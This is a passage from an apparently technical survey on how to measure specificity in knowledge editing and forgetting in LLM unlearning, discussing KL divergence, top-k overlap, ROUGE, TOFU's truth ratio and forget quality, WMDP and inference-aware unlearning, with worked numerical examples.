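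Liu and colleagues attribute this to *fluency bias*, meaning that parts of an answer are likely whatever the question was. In their example, the question is where a man called Mike works. Once teacher forcing has supplied "Massachusetts", a model will probably continue with "Institute of Technology" even if it has no information about Mike, so an edit could erase the fact without changing most of the score.

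An evaluator can estimate this bias by pairing each gold answer with a question from a different test item. As a hypothetical example, if token accuracy is 38% with the right questions and 35% with the wrong ones, only three percentage points depend on the question.

The 81.2% on CounterFact is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from fluency bias, but a model can also know something about a subject without giving the gold answer. If the model believes Mike works somewhere in Chicago, it has a good reason to prefer "Illinois Institute of Technology" to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Replacing Mike with an invented person would show how much of the preference depends on Mike.

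### KL divergence and top-k overlap

To compare the edited model with the unedited one instead, Liu and colleagues look at the probabilities that each model assigns to the next token immediately after the question. Let p be the unedited model's distribution and p′ the edited model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence adds up a term for every token v in the vocabulary:

D(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) ÷ p′(v)).

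It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Tokens that the unedited model thought likely count for more.

The second measure takes the k most probable tokens from each model:

top-k overlap = number of tokens on both lists ÷ k.

Suppose an editor has changed a model to output Lusaka as the capital of Namibia and now tests it on the prompt "The capital of Botswana is". To keep the sum short, suppose only four tokens can come next.

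| Next token | Before the edit | After the edit | Term in the KL sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gabor" (from "Gaborone") | 50% | 40% | 0.112 |
| "a" | 25% | 20% | 0.056 |
| "the" | 20% | 10% | 0.139 |
| "Lus" (from "Lusaka") | 5% | 30% | −0.090 |

The KL divergence is about 0.22. Top-1 overlap is 100% because "Gabor" is still the most probable token, but top-2 overlap is 50% because "Lus" has replaced "a" in second place. For the same reason that top-1 overlap is 100%, scores based on the gold answer would show no change, even though "Lus" is now six times as probable as before.

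The two measures can also disagree, so it is safer to report both. In the earlier example, a wrong capital has a probability of 41% and the right one 39%. If an edit swaps those probabilities, top-1 overlap falls to zero, but the KL divergence is only 0.001. Top-10 overlap can also exaggerate the effect of an edit. If a model assigns 99% probability to its first token, an edit could replace the other nine tokens in the top 10, which share the remaining 1%. Overlap would then fall to 10%, with almost no effect on what the model writes.

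Liu and colleagues present KL divergence as a baseline for this purpose. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues had already proposed it for neighbouring subjects in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023). They also introduced CounterFact+, which adapts its test prompts to the edit, and found that the original CounterFact had missed side effects of ROME and MEMIT.

### Higher accuracy with fewer answers preserved

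Liu and colleagues then compared ten editing methods, making 2,000 edits at once from each dataset. These are some of the zsRE results for Llama 3, all on questions that the edits should not have affected:

| Editor | Strict accuracy | Token accuracy | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 38.6% | 0 | 100% |
| MEMIT | 5.1% | 43.3% | 0.59 | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 6.8% | 45.3% | 0.92 | 32.6% |
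| AdaEdit | 10.0% | 48.0% | 2.19 | 13.8% |
| PMET | 9.9% | 47.8% | 2.29 | 13.1% |
| RLEdit | 5.0% | 36.7% | 3.51 | 1.7% |

MEMIT raises strict accuracy from 0.2% to 5.1%, but it changes the most probable first token for 54.0% of the questions. AdaEdit has the highest gold accuracy of all ten methods, but it changes that token for 86% of the questions.

Liu and colleagues observe that the unedited model doesn't always get the best gold score, but they don't explain why. The edits probably change the format of the answers, though this is an inference. Each zsRE edit makes a short answer follow directly after a question. The unedited Llama 3 might begin with "Desmond Doss's father was played by", which fails the strict test. After 2,000 edits, it might begin with "Hugo Weaving" and pass without having learned anything about the film. This effect could be large, because the unedited model's answers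 matched about 33% of the gold answers in meaning, but only 0.2% passed the strict test.

If this is right, the change in format also explains part of the fall in overlap, and it would be too strong to say that MEMIT damaged the model's knowledge on more than half the questions. An evaluator could test this by letting both models write freely and having a judge mark the answers. If the share of right answers stays near 33%, the edits have mostly changed the wording. A drop to 20% would mean that they have destroyed facts and that the higher strict accuracy is misleading.

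RLEdit's changes are harder to excuse. It changed nearly every first token and had by far the highest KL divergence of the ten methods, but its token accuracy fell by less than two points. Much of the remaining accuracy is probably due to fluency bias, since teacher forcing supplies the start of each gold answer.

Meng and colleagues blamed zsRE's insensitivity on its choice of unrelated questions. These results also show that the scoring was at least part of the problem, because comparing the model's outputs before and after editing reveals large changes on questions of the same kind.

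### Sensitivity to the strength of an edit

A good specificity score should get worse as an edit disturbs more of the model. Liu and colleagues tested this with MEMIT, which has a setting that controls the disturbance. MEMIT looks for a change Δ to a layer's weights W that minimises

Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖².

Here kᵢ is the layer's input for an edited fact, mᵢ is the output that would produce the requested answer, and kⱼ is the layer's input for a fact that should stay the same. The second sum is the *regulariser*, which penalises changes to the layer's output for the facts that should stay the same. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger.

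They varied λ from 150 to 1.5 million, around the usual value of 15,000. Including the unedited model, this gave six cases to rank. They used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of cases, to measure how closely each measure's ranking agreed with the size of the disturbance. τ is 1 if two measures put all the pairs in the same order, and close to 0 if their orders are unrelated. The table gives the results for Llama 3, where "spread" is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in percentage points.

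| Score | CounterFact spread | CounterFact τ | zsRE spread | zsRE τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 2.5 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.73 |
| Neighbourhood score | 2.6 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Token accuracy | – | – | 4.9 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Top-1 overlap | 25.9 | 1.00 | 70.6 | 1.00 |

The τ values are absolute, so they don't show whether a score rises or falls as the disturbance grows. On zsRE, both gold scores mostly rise. The 0.73 means that the score usually ranks the more disturbed model higher, though a reader could mistake it for fairly good agreement.

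The neighbourhood score does better than the paper's general conclusion of weak correlation suggests. On Llama 3, it misorders only one of the 15 pairs, although its values are so close that small differences between editors would be hard to detect. On Qwen2.5 7B, it ranks all six cases correctly and falls from 85.8% to 68.5%. Top-1 overlap falls much further, to 53.8%, but the older neighbourhood score also clearly detects the side effects.

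Token accuracy on zsRE has no such safeguard. With λ at 1,500, Qwen's token accuracy was 39.1%, slightly above the unedited model's 38.6%, but its top-1 overlap was 5.6%.

### Rankings across datasets

Liu and colleagues also expected editing methods to rank similarly on both datasets, since a method that preserves other answers well on one should usually do so on the other. For the ten methods on Llama 3, the rank correlation (τ) between the datasets was 0.97 by top-1 overlap and 0.75 by KL divergence, but only 0.28 by strict accuracy and −0.09 by the remaining gold scores.

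That last figure is not a fair comparison, because the CounterFact ranking uses neighbourhood score and the zsRE ranking uses token accuracy, and two different tests may well disagree. Stability also doesn't prove that a measure is right. If overlap mainly reflected changes in how answers begin, it could rank the editors the same way on both datasets and still be a poor measure of whether facts changed.

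The rankings are also less stable on other models. On GPT-2 XL, the τ for top-1 overlap drops to 0.47, and the choice of k can change which editor looks better. On that model, AlphaEdit scores higher than MEMIT on zsRE by top-1 overlap (73.0% to 70.6%) but lower by top-5 overlap (45.0% to 47.1%). An evaluator should therefore fix k in advance or report results for several values.

The measurements seem to be repeatable. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both measures on 200 edits from each dataset. For MEMIT on Llama 3, they found top-1 overlaps of 77.4% on CounterFact and 45.1% on zsRE, close to the 76.8% and 46.0% that Liu and colleagues report. AlphaEdit again preserved less than MEMIT on both datasets, although their neighbourhood scores were nearly the same (87.2% and 87.7%).

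### What a single token leaves out

Both new measures use only the distribution for the first token of the answer. If a model answers "The capital of Botswana is Gaborone" before an edit and "The capital of Botswana is Lusaka" after it, top-1 overlap is 100%. If it gives the same capital both times but changes its opening from "The" to "It", top-1 overlap is zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first position doesn't capture the rest of the text, and consider this a reasonable tradeoff for a simple test. The tradeoff is more reasonable for CounterFact, whose prompts are sentences to complete, than for zsRE, where Llama 3 seldom starts with the gold answer.

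*KLOD* shows how much it matters where KL divergence is measured. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, it measures the divergence on unrelated prompts both within the prompt and across the answer.

| Editor | KL within the prompt | KL across the answer |
|---|---|---|
| KLOD | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| LocFT-BF | 2.48 | 10.14 |
| UltraEdit | 3.22 | 4.52 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.54 | 4.81 |

LocFT-BF, a form of fine-tuning, disturbs the model less than UltraEdit and AlphaEdit when measured within the prompt, but more than twice as much when measured across the answer. The answer positions matter more to a user. But the fixed answer text may not be what the original or the edited model would have written, so this measure can't replace reading what the models generate freely.

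*HoReN* (2026) compares several output tokens instead. It takes the last n tokens of each model's output and reports the share of positions where the two models match. The gold answer is used only to set n, which is its length in tokens. If the models write freely, one extra word can shift the tokens and make two equivalent answers look different.

### What the validation proves

The regulariser is a convenient standard for testing the scores because Liu and colleagues could control it, but it limits nearly the same thing that the scores measure. It limits how far an edit moves a layer's output for other facts, while KL divergence measures how far the edit moves the model's final output. Good agreement therefore shows that the new measures detect disturbance, but not that the disturbance matters to anyone. Liu and colleagues accept that the strength of the regulariser doesn't fully determine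 specificity.

Average disturbance in the edited layers and KL divergence can also rank regularisers differently. On Qwen with zsRE, the weakest regulariser allowed the largest disturbance but produced a lower KL divergence than the next weakest (4.76 versus 5.02).

A stronger validation would have people read pairs of answers from before and after an edit and mark which pairs differ in meaning. The best specificity score would be the one that most accurately predicts their marks.

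### Corrected errors and facts that ought to change

Like any comparison with the model's own answers, the new measures count a corrected error as damage. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) even defines any deviation from the original answer as a violation of locality. This problem affects zsRE most, because the unedited Llama 3 disagreed with two thirds of the gold answers.

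Some measures from 2026 combine the two targets. Huang and colleagues, in the study of ripple effects, count damage only when the model got a protected fact right before the edit and gets it wrong afterwards. Averaged over five editors on GPT-J, this happened to 65% of the protected facts in RippleEdits. Their rate divides by all the protected facts, including those the model got wrong before the edit, so a model that knows little will seem safe. In the earlier example of 100 questions, where an edit spoils 10 of 40 right answers, this rate would be 10%, although the model has lost 25% of what it knew.

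*When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) applies a similar rule to models that complete fact triples by ranking possible objects. It counts damage only when a known correct answer falls out of the top k, so smaller shifts are ignored. It also reports the share of edits that succeed without damaging any protected fact. Studies of language models could usefully report the same share, because separate averages for efficacy and specificity don't show whether the successful edits are the ones that cause damage.

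All these measures assume that an edit should leave every protected fact unchanged. Huang and colleagues had a language model audit their automatically generated sets of protected facts, and it accepted 94 to 97% of those it checked, depending on the dataset. With the rest, a measure could count a correct consequence of an edit as damage, or the reverse.

### Different formulas under the same name

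Papers from 2026 still use "locality" for different tests. *MuEdit* (2026) scores it as top-1 accuracy on a listed answer, and uses "specificity" for whether the edit itself succeeded, which most papers call efficacy or reliability. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tests whether the probability of the model's original output has stayed the same. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments, starts from the formula in the EasyEdit library, which checks whether the old and new answers are equal. It adds a "neighbourhood score" based on shifts in probability. A higher score is worse, unlike on the CounterFact score of the same name.

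Papers also differ in which earlier model they compare the edited model with. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), which edits models that process images and text, uses KL divergence to compare the model after each edit with the model just before that edit. This suits a study of single edits, but it can hide gradual drift, because a thousand edits that each make a tiny change could together replace most of the model's other answers. HoReN compares the final model with the original, which is the right comparison for someone about to replace the original with the edited model.

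A reader should therefore check the formula behind each locality score before comparing two of them. It also helps to check efficacy, because an editor that does nothing preserves everything. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the editor WISE kept 97.7% of first tokens on CounterFact, but its efficacy was only 18.0%.

### When gold accuracy is still needed

Showing that an edited model is as accurate or as useful as before requires gold accuracy, because KL divergence and overlap don't distinguish better answers from worse ones. *KLOD* reports both kinds of score after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. In the table, locality is agreement with the unedited model on unrelated prompts, and capability is average performance on five benchmarks, including mathematics, general knowledge and translation.

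| Editor | Locality | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62.1 |
| KLOD | 44.8% | 60.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 15.8% | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 6.4% | 60.8 |

UltraEdit preserves fewer of the model's answers than AlphaEdit, but it keeps nearly all of the model's measured ability, while AlphaEdit loses more than half. KLOD and UltraEdit have the same capability score but very different locality scores. The locality column would badly mislead someone choosing a model for translation, though it still matters to anyone who has already checked the original model's answers.

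The problems that Liu and colleagues found are mostly with how researchers measure gold accuracy. An evaluator can avoid many of them by having a judge score freely generated answers and by counting right answers gained and lost separately. KL divergence is also useful, because it takes little enough compute to run on many thousands of questions, and people can then read the answers where the distribution moved most. They should also read a random sample of the other answers, since an answer may change later on even when its first token's distribution barely moves.

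## Scoring whether a fact has been unlearned

A model that stops giving the gold answer to a question about its forget set may have lost the fact and be guessing. It may also be refusing to answer, repeating a substitute it learned during unlearning, or too damaged to answer anything. A score based only on whether the model gives the gold answer counts all of these as forgetting.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show how much outcomes can differ on a single question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, then used several methods to unlearn a tenth of it. The question was what the father of one author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, does for a living. They also trained reference models that never saw this author.

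| Model | Typical answers |
|---|---|
| Reference model | A videographer, a dermatologist, a massage therapist |
| Gradient ascent | The word "narratives", over and over |
| NPO, which pushes the forget set's answers below their original probability | Gibberish about hairdressers and electricians |
| DPO, which trains the model to prefer one answer to another | A refusal, or "civil engineer" |
| IHL, a newer loss function | The word "the", over and over |

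Only the reference model behaves like a model that lacks the fact. The "civil engineer" answer may even be left over from the training data, since the reference model gave that sentence an extremely low probability.

### Low overlap with the gold answer

Many unlearning studies score answers with ROUGE-L recall. It finds the longest series of words that the model's answer and the gold answer share in the same order:

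ROUGE-L recall = words in the longest shared series ÷ words in the gold answer.

One of TOFU's gold answers is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", which has ten words. A model that writes the same sentence but ends it with "Romance" matches eight of them and scores 80% for word overlap. A model that answers "Historical fiction" scores 20%. A study that treats low overlap as forgetting would conclude that the second model had forgotten more, even though its answer is right. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports a real case in which an unlearned model was asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The ROUGE-L score had dropped from 1.00 to 0.20, but the response still contained "English".

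A score of zero is also the wrong goal, because models that don't know a fact rarely score zero. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5 before either model had seen its invented authors. The models scored 36% and 44%, presumably because the gold answers repeat words from the questions.

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) found the same with real texts. They trained models on BBC news articles and on the Harry Potter books, and trained reference models on the retain sets alone. The table shows average ROUGE scores, in percent, for answers to questions about the texts.

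| Model | News, forget set | News, retain set | Books, forget set | Books, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both sets | 63.9 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Reference model | 33.1 | 55.0 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 10.7 |

Gradient ascent and NPO get perfect forgetting scores because they destroy the model. The last method comes close to the reference model on the news forget set but also loses half of the retain set. Lee and colleagues say that an unlearned model should ideally behave like the reference model, yet they still mark lower scores on the forget set as better. By that standard, a score of zero on the news questions is 33 points too low.

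In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well ROUGE detects knowledge by training 30 small models on text containing a set of TOFU facts and 30 on similar text without them. The facts appeared in varied forms, such as biographies and rewordings. If one model is picked at random from each group, the model trained on the facts gets the higher ROUGE score 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. ROUGE is therefore informative, but it puts about one pair in five in the wrong order, which makes it too unreliable for deciding whether a particular model has forgotten something.

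*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) also counts low ROUGE-L recall as success, but many of its questions ask the model to fill in a blank. The expected answer is then only the missing piece of a sentence, so shared wording matters less. The benchmark covers 200 famous people with 3,268 fill-in-the-blank questions, 2,879 ordinary questions and 6,984 adversarial ones, which use tricks such as role play or asking for the fact in reverse. Unlearned models revealed more of what they were meant to forget under the adversarial and fill-in-the-blank questions than under the ordinary ones, so testing only ordinary questions overestimates how much a model has forgotten.

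### The truth ratio

TOFU's main measure of forgetting compares the unlearned model with a reference model. Maini and colleagues wanted to know whether a model still prefers the right answer to wrong ones, even when it no longer writes the right answer. For each question q they had GPT-4 write a paraphrase ã of the gold answer and five wrong answers in a similar form. The paraphrase for Carmen Montenegro says that her primary literary genre is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers says that it is romance. The truth ratio is

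R = average of p(wrong answer | q)^(1/length) ÷ p(ã | q)^(1/length),

where length is the number of tokens in each answer, so that long answers aren't penalised. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because training inflates the probability of the exact wording in the dataset.

Suppose a model gives the paraphrase a length-adjusted probability of 0.40 and the five wrong answers an average of 0.10. The truth ratio is then 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so the right answer has a higher probability than the wrong answers do on average. A ratio of 1 means the two probabilities are equal, and a ratio above 1 means the wrong answers have the higher average.

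A model that never saw the facts doesn't produce a ratio of 1 on every question, so an unlearned model shouldn't be expected to either. The model that never saw them may assign a higher probability to romance as the genre for one name and to historical fiction for another. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) compared two unlearned models with a retrained one and found that the model with more ratios near 1 matched the retrained model less closely, because the retrained model's ratios were more extreme.

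Papers also differ in how they calculate the ratio. *Replay What Matters* (2026) takes the geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities, where TOFU takes the ordinary average. If one wrong answer has a probability of 0.50, the other four have 0.01 each, and the paraphrased right answer has 0.10, TOFU's formula gives a ratio of 1.08 and the geometric mean gives 0.22. The first ratio suggests that the model finds right and wrong answers about equally probable, and the second that it finds the right answer much more probable.

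### Forget quality, step by step

To turn the truth ratios into one score, Maini and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers. The evaluator first calculates R for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference model. For each possible value of R, the evaluator then works out what share of each model's ratios are at or below it. These are invented results:

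| Truth ratio at or below | Unlearned model | Reference model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 45% | 25% | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 65% | 55% | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 80% | 80% | 0.00 |

The test uses only the largest gap, D, which is 0.20 here. From D and the number of questions n, it calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the *forget quality*. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation:

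forget quality ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²).

TOFU's three forget sets cover 2, 10 and 20 authors, which makes 40, 200 and 400 questions. When the gap between the models, D, is 0.20, forget quality (a p-value) is about 0.40 for the smallest set, 0.0007 for the middle one and 0.0000002 for the largest. Maini and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05, so the same gap passes on 40 questions but fails on 200 or 400. A high p-value shows only that the test didn't detect a difference, and a test with fewer questions is less likely to detect one. Evaluators should publish D along with the p-value, because D measures the size of the difference and means the same thing for every forget set.

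The test also ignores which ratio belongs to which question. If an unlearned model still favours the right answer on 50 questions where the reference model doesn't, and the reverse happens on 50 others, the two sets of ratios can look identical. Comparing the models question by question would reveal the difference.

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried produced a useful model that passed. On the smallest forget set, forget quality never exceeded 0.01. On the larger ones, some models scored high but became unusable, and one ended a sentence about an author's career with "running running running". *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports that the model with the best forget quality on the smallest set, 0.016, had a utility of zero. The others scored below 0.001 on forget quality and still reproduced about 90% of the gold wording.

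For this reason TOFU reports utility as well as forget quality. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, from three measures on each of three sets of questions that the model should still answer. One score near zero is enough to make utility low. If eight of the scores are 0.90 and one is 0.01, their ordinary average is 0.80 but their harmonic mean is 0.08.

### How much the reference answer matters

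Cho and colleagues tested whether forget quality depends on TOFU's choice to use a paraphrase of each answer instead of the original. They used gradient ascent to unlearn the smallest forget set. On their logarithmic scale, where 0 is perfect, the unlearned model scored −5.03 with the paraphrases and −31.05 with the original answers. The model had scored −20.73 before unlearning, so the usual test, which uses paraphrases, showed a big improvement. But the unlearned model still reproduced answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

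The size of that drop is doubtful. Cho and colleagues describe the scale as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, but with 40 questions per model the test cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻²³. A score of −31.05 would need more data or a different logarithm. The direction is much more certain, because the recited answers confirm it. A score of −5.03 still fails TOFU's threshold, whichever logarithm is used. It is a mistake to treat an improvement in forget quality as forgetting when the test still distinguishes the two models.

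Cho and colleagues propose to drop fixed answers altogether. Their measure, FADE, samples 100 answers per question from each model and asks how probable the other model finds them:

FADE = average of ln(p_ref ÷ p_un) over the reference model's answers + average of ln(p_un ÷ p_ref) over the unlearned model's answers,

where p_ref and p_un are the probabilities that the reference model and the unlearned model give to an answer. This is the KL divergence taken in both directions over whole answers. Zero means that the models answer alike. To find out how close to zero a perfect method could get, Cho and colleagues measured FADE between reference models trained from different random seeds.

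None of the five unlearning methods came near that level. Two of them, gradient ascent and a variant that also trains on the retain set, moved further from the reference model as unlearning went on. IHL had nearly perfect forget quality on the largest forget set, but it was also the method that answered the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father by repeating "the".

That is good evidence against relying on forget quality alone. But reference models differ a lot from one another. The three in the study assigned "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. FADE also counts every difference as a fault, including a refusal that a developer might want.

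This standard is open to a serious objection when the facts concern real people. A model that behaves as if it had never seen someone's data will make something up, as the reference models did when they called Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father a dermatologist. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a line of research that accepts this and holds that an unlearned model should give the same specific wrong answer as a retrained one. This does no harm when the author is invented, but for a living person it replaces a private fact with a false one, and a refusal would be better. The reference model is the right target for the claim that training data no longer influences a model, but not for every purpose people have in asking for unlearning.

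### Chance accuracy in WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses four-option questions to measure dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. It counts an unlearning method as successful if the method brings accuracy close to the 25% expected from blind guessing and leaves other abilities intact. The benchmark originally had 4,157 questions, but *TULIP* (2026) counts 3,668. *TULIP* still uses the 25% mark.

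The paper's own method, CUT, pushes the model's internal activations on dangerous text towards those of a novice. MMLU, a general exam, measures what the model has kept.

| Model | Biology | Computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

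The evaluator takes the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer, so the model cannot refuse, and a broken model will also score near 25%. Li and colleagues therefore added other tests. They trained classifiers on the activations to pick the right option, and these did only slightly better than chance, which is some evidence that unlearning had not merely suppressed the answers in the model's output. An automated attack that extracted answers from the original Yi model in under 50 steps got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. They take this as a sign of robustness, but they tried the attack on only two questions, and a model damaged on these subjects would also produce gibberish. Accuracy on the neighbouring MMLU subjects of virology and computer security fell sharply.

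Chance is probably a stricter target than a reference model's score. A model that had never read a paper about dangerous pathogens could still rule out some options with ordinary biology, and would score above 25%. Someone who wants to prevent misuse may accept the extra loss of ability, but a score at chance would show that the model is less capable than one that never saw the data.

### From 60% to 25%, and from 60% to 10%

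Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 four-option questions correctly (60%). One unlearning method reduces this to 50 (25%), and another to 20 (10%). If a lower score counts as better unlearning, the second method ranks higher.

Blind guessing would average 50 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, and would score 20 or lower less than once in a million tries. The second model is therefore probably avoiding the right answers rather than guessing.

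The second method may have taught the model to avoid the right option on questions it could originally answer. If the original model knew some answers and guessed blindly at the rest, it knew about 93, because 93 plus a quarter of the other 107 is about 120. A model that avoided the right option on all 93 and guessed on the rest would get about 27 right, which is close enough to 20 for chance to explain the difference. If so, the model hasn't lost anything it knew, and someone could exploit that by rejecting its choice and picking at random from the other three options. This would give about 60 right answers out of 200, or 30%, which is better than the 25% expected from guessing.

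A damaged model can score below chance without any information about the answers. If it always chooses option A, and A is right for only 10% of the questions, it will score 10%. To rule this out first, the evaluator can ask each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time. A model that always chooses A will then score exactly 25%, while one that avoids the right answers will still score below 25%.

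The first method's 25% isn't proof of forgetting either. If the model is now guessing, it should score about 25% on both the 120 questions it used to get right (30 correct) and the 80 it used to get wrong (20 correct). If it instead gets 10 of the 120 and 40 of the 80, the total is still 50, but the model is avoiding answers it knew. Publishing both numbers takes one extra line and lets readers tell these cases apart.

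Lee and colleagues found a similar overshoot in the probability a model assigns to a text. They compared articles from the forget set with articles from the same source that the model was never trained on, scoring each article by its least probable words. For the reference model, the forget-set article scored as less probable than the unseen one in about 47% of pairs, which is close to chance. After NPO with training on the retain set, the figure was about 97%, so an outsider could have used the low scores to pick out the forget-set articles. Yet that model still scored 54.6 on questions about the same articles, against 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for the reference model, which means unlearning had suppressed the wording but left much of the content.

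*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) treats lower WMDP accuracy as better. This is harmless as long as every method stays above 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, but below that point higher accuracy should rank as better.

### Real facts without a reference model

TOFU and MUSE can use reference models because they add the facts in a short round of fine-tuning and can repeat that round without the forget set. For facts that a model learned in its original training, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes retraining as computationally infeasible, and evaluations rely on substitutes. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still lists guarantees of forgetting among the field's unsolved problems.

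RWKU gives an unlearning method only the name of the person to forget and the original model. Jin and colleagues chose the 200 most viewed people from a list of famous names, so that most models would have learned about them, and kept only questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. Maini and colleagues doubt that this is the right case to study. They ask what it could mean to forget a former president, and expect deletion requests to come from private people who appear in a handful of documents. They are probably right about the requests, but facts that a model learned from a few rounds of fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than facts that appeared in thousands of pages of its training data, so success on TOFU doesn't show that a method would work on RWKU.

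For real facts, an evaluator can estimate how a model would answer without having learned them by asking about similar things it cannot have learned. MUSE has held-out articles for this, and Jin and colleagues used recent Wikipedia pages to check that their models remembered famous people better than unseen material. The same comparison could serve as a standard for unlearning. Suppose a model correctly guesses the nationality of 15% of people whose pages appeared after its training ended. If an unlearned model gets about 15% right on similar people from the forget set, it is behaving as if it had never read about them, but if it gets only 2% right, it is avoiding the answers. The comparison depends on how well the two groups match, because recent pages may cover more obscure people whose names give fewer clues to their nationality.

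All of these standards assume that the model knew the fact before unlearning. Jin and colleagues also tested Phi-3, but if they filtered the questions only with Llama 3, Phi-3 may never have known some of the facts it seems to have forgotten. Forget quality has the same problem, because a model that never learned the forget set resembles the reference model and so scores close to 1 before any unlearning.

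### Facts that other facts reveal

A model that no longer states a fact may still retain enough related knowledge to infer it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They count a fact as unlearned only if a strong adversary with access to the model's related knowledge cannot infer it.

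Wei and colleagues' test starts from the subject of the forgotten triple and uses Wikidata to list nearby people, places and things. For each possible triple, it asks the unlearned model whether the statement is true, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". It keeps the triples that the model accepts with enough confidence, continues from their objects, and stops after a set number of steps. A judge model then rates how strongly the network of accepted triples supports the forgotten fact. Wei and colleagues found that tests of the fact alone overestimate forgetting, and that even related facts the model holds with low confidence can reveal the forgotten one. They report that the judge's ratings agreed closely with those of human experts.

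They measure confidence by entropy, which is low when one option has most of the probability:

H = −Σ P × log₂ P, summed over the three options.

A triple counts if the model answers "Yes" and the entropy H is at most 1. If the model gives "Yes" 51% and "No" 49%, the entropy is just under 1 and the triple counts. If it gives "Yes" 70% and the other two options 15% each, the entropy is about 1.18 and the triple doesn't count, even though "Yes" is much more probable. Requiring a minimum probability for "Yes" would avoid this.

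Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use this idea to choose what to unlearn. In their example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still recover it from the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. A chain of facts is only as strong as its weakest link, so they set

confidence in a chain = lowest confidence among its facts.

A fact is deeply unlearned if the model's confidence in the fact and in every chain that supports it is at or below a chosen threshold.

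Their method, DUMIC, adds up the model's confidence in the facts to be removed and looks for the set with the lowest total that breaks every chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is 90% sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 80% sure that he is Ginny's, and 90% sure that Molly is Ron's mother and 60% sure that she is Ginny's. Removing the two facts about Ginny's parents breaks both chains, with a total of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Removing all four facts would bring the total to 3.2.

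Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, far newer and larger models than those in most of this research. They kept only facts that each model answered correctly and confidently in a multiple-choice test. They report that unlearning only the target fact left it reliably inferable, and that DUMIC produced deeper forgetting while doing less harm than removing every supporting fact. The score covers only the chains the search found, so the fact may still be inferable through a chain it missed.

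Inference-aware scores conflict with the reference-model standard. A model trained on everything except the statement that Ron and Ginny are siblings could still learn who their parents are and infer that the two are siblings. An unlearned model that can do the same passes TOFU's standard but fails Wang and colleagues' standard. DUMIC also deletes true facts outside the deletion request, which a specificity score would count as damage. Wang and colleagues' stricter standard makes sense when the fact itself is dangerous or private. If someone just wants their document removed from the training data, the unlearned model need only match one retrained without that document. If the supporting facts are on Wikipedia, an adversary can infer the deleted fact without using the model.

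### GONE and editing methods as baselines

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) test inference more simply, by asking questions. They generated direct, reworded, reversed, and two- or three-step questions from Wikidata triples, and kept those that the original model answered correctly. They chose retained facts that were far from the forgotten ones in the database, so that the retained facts could not reveal them.

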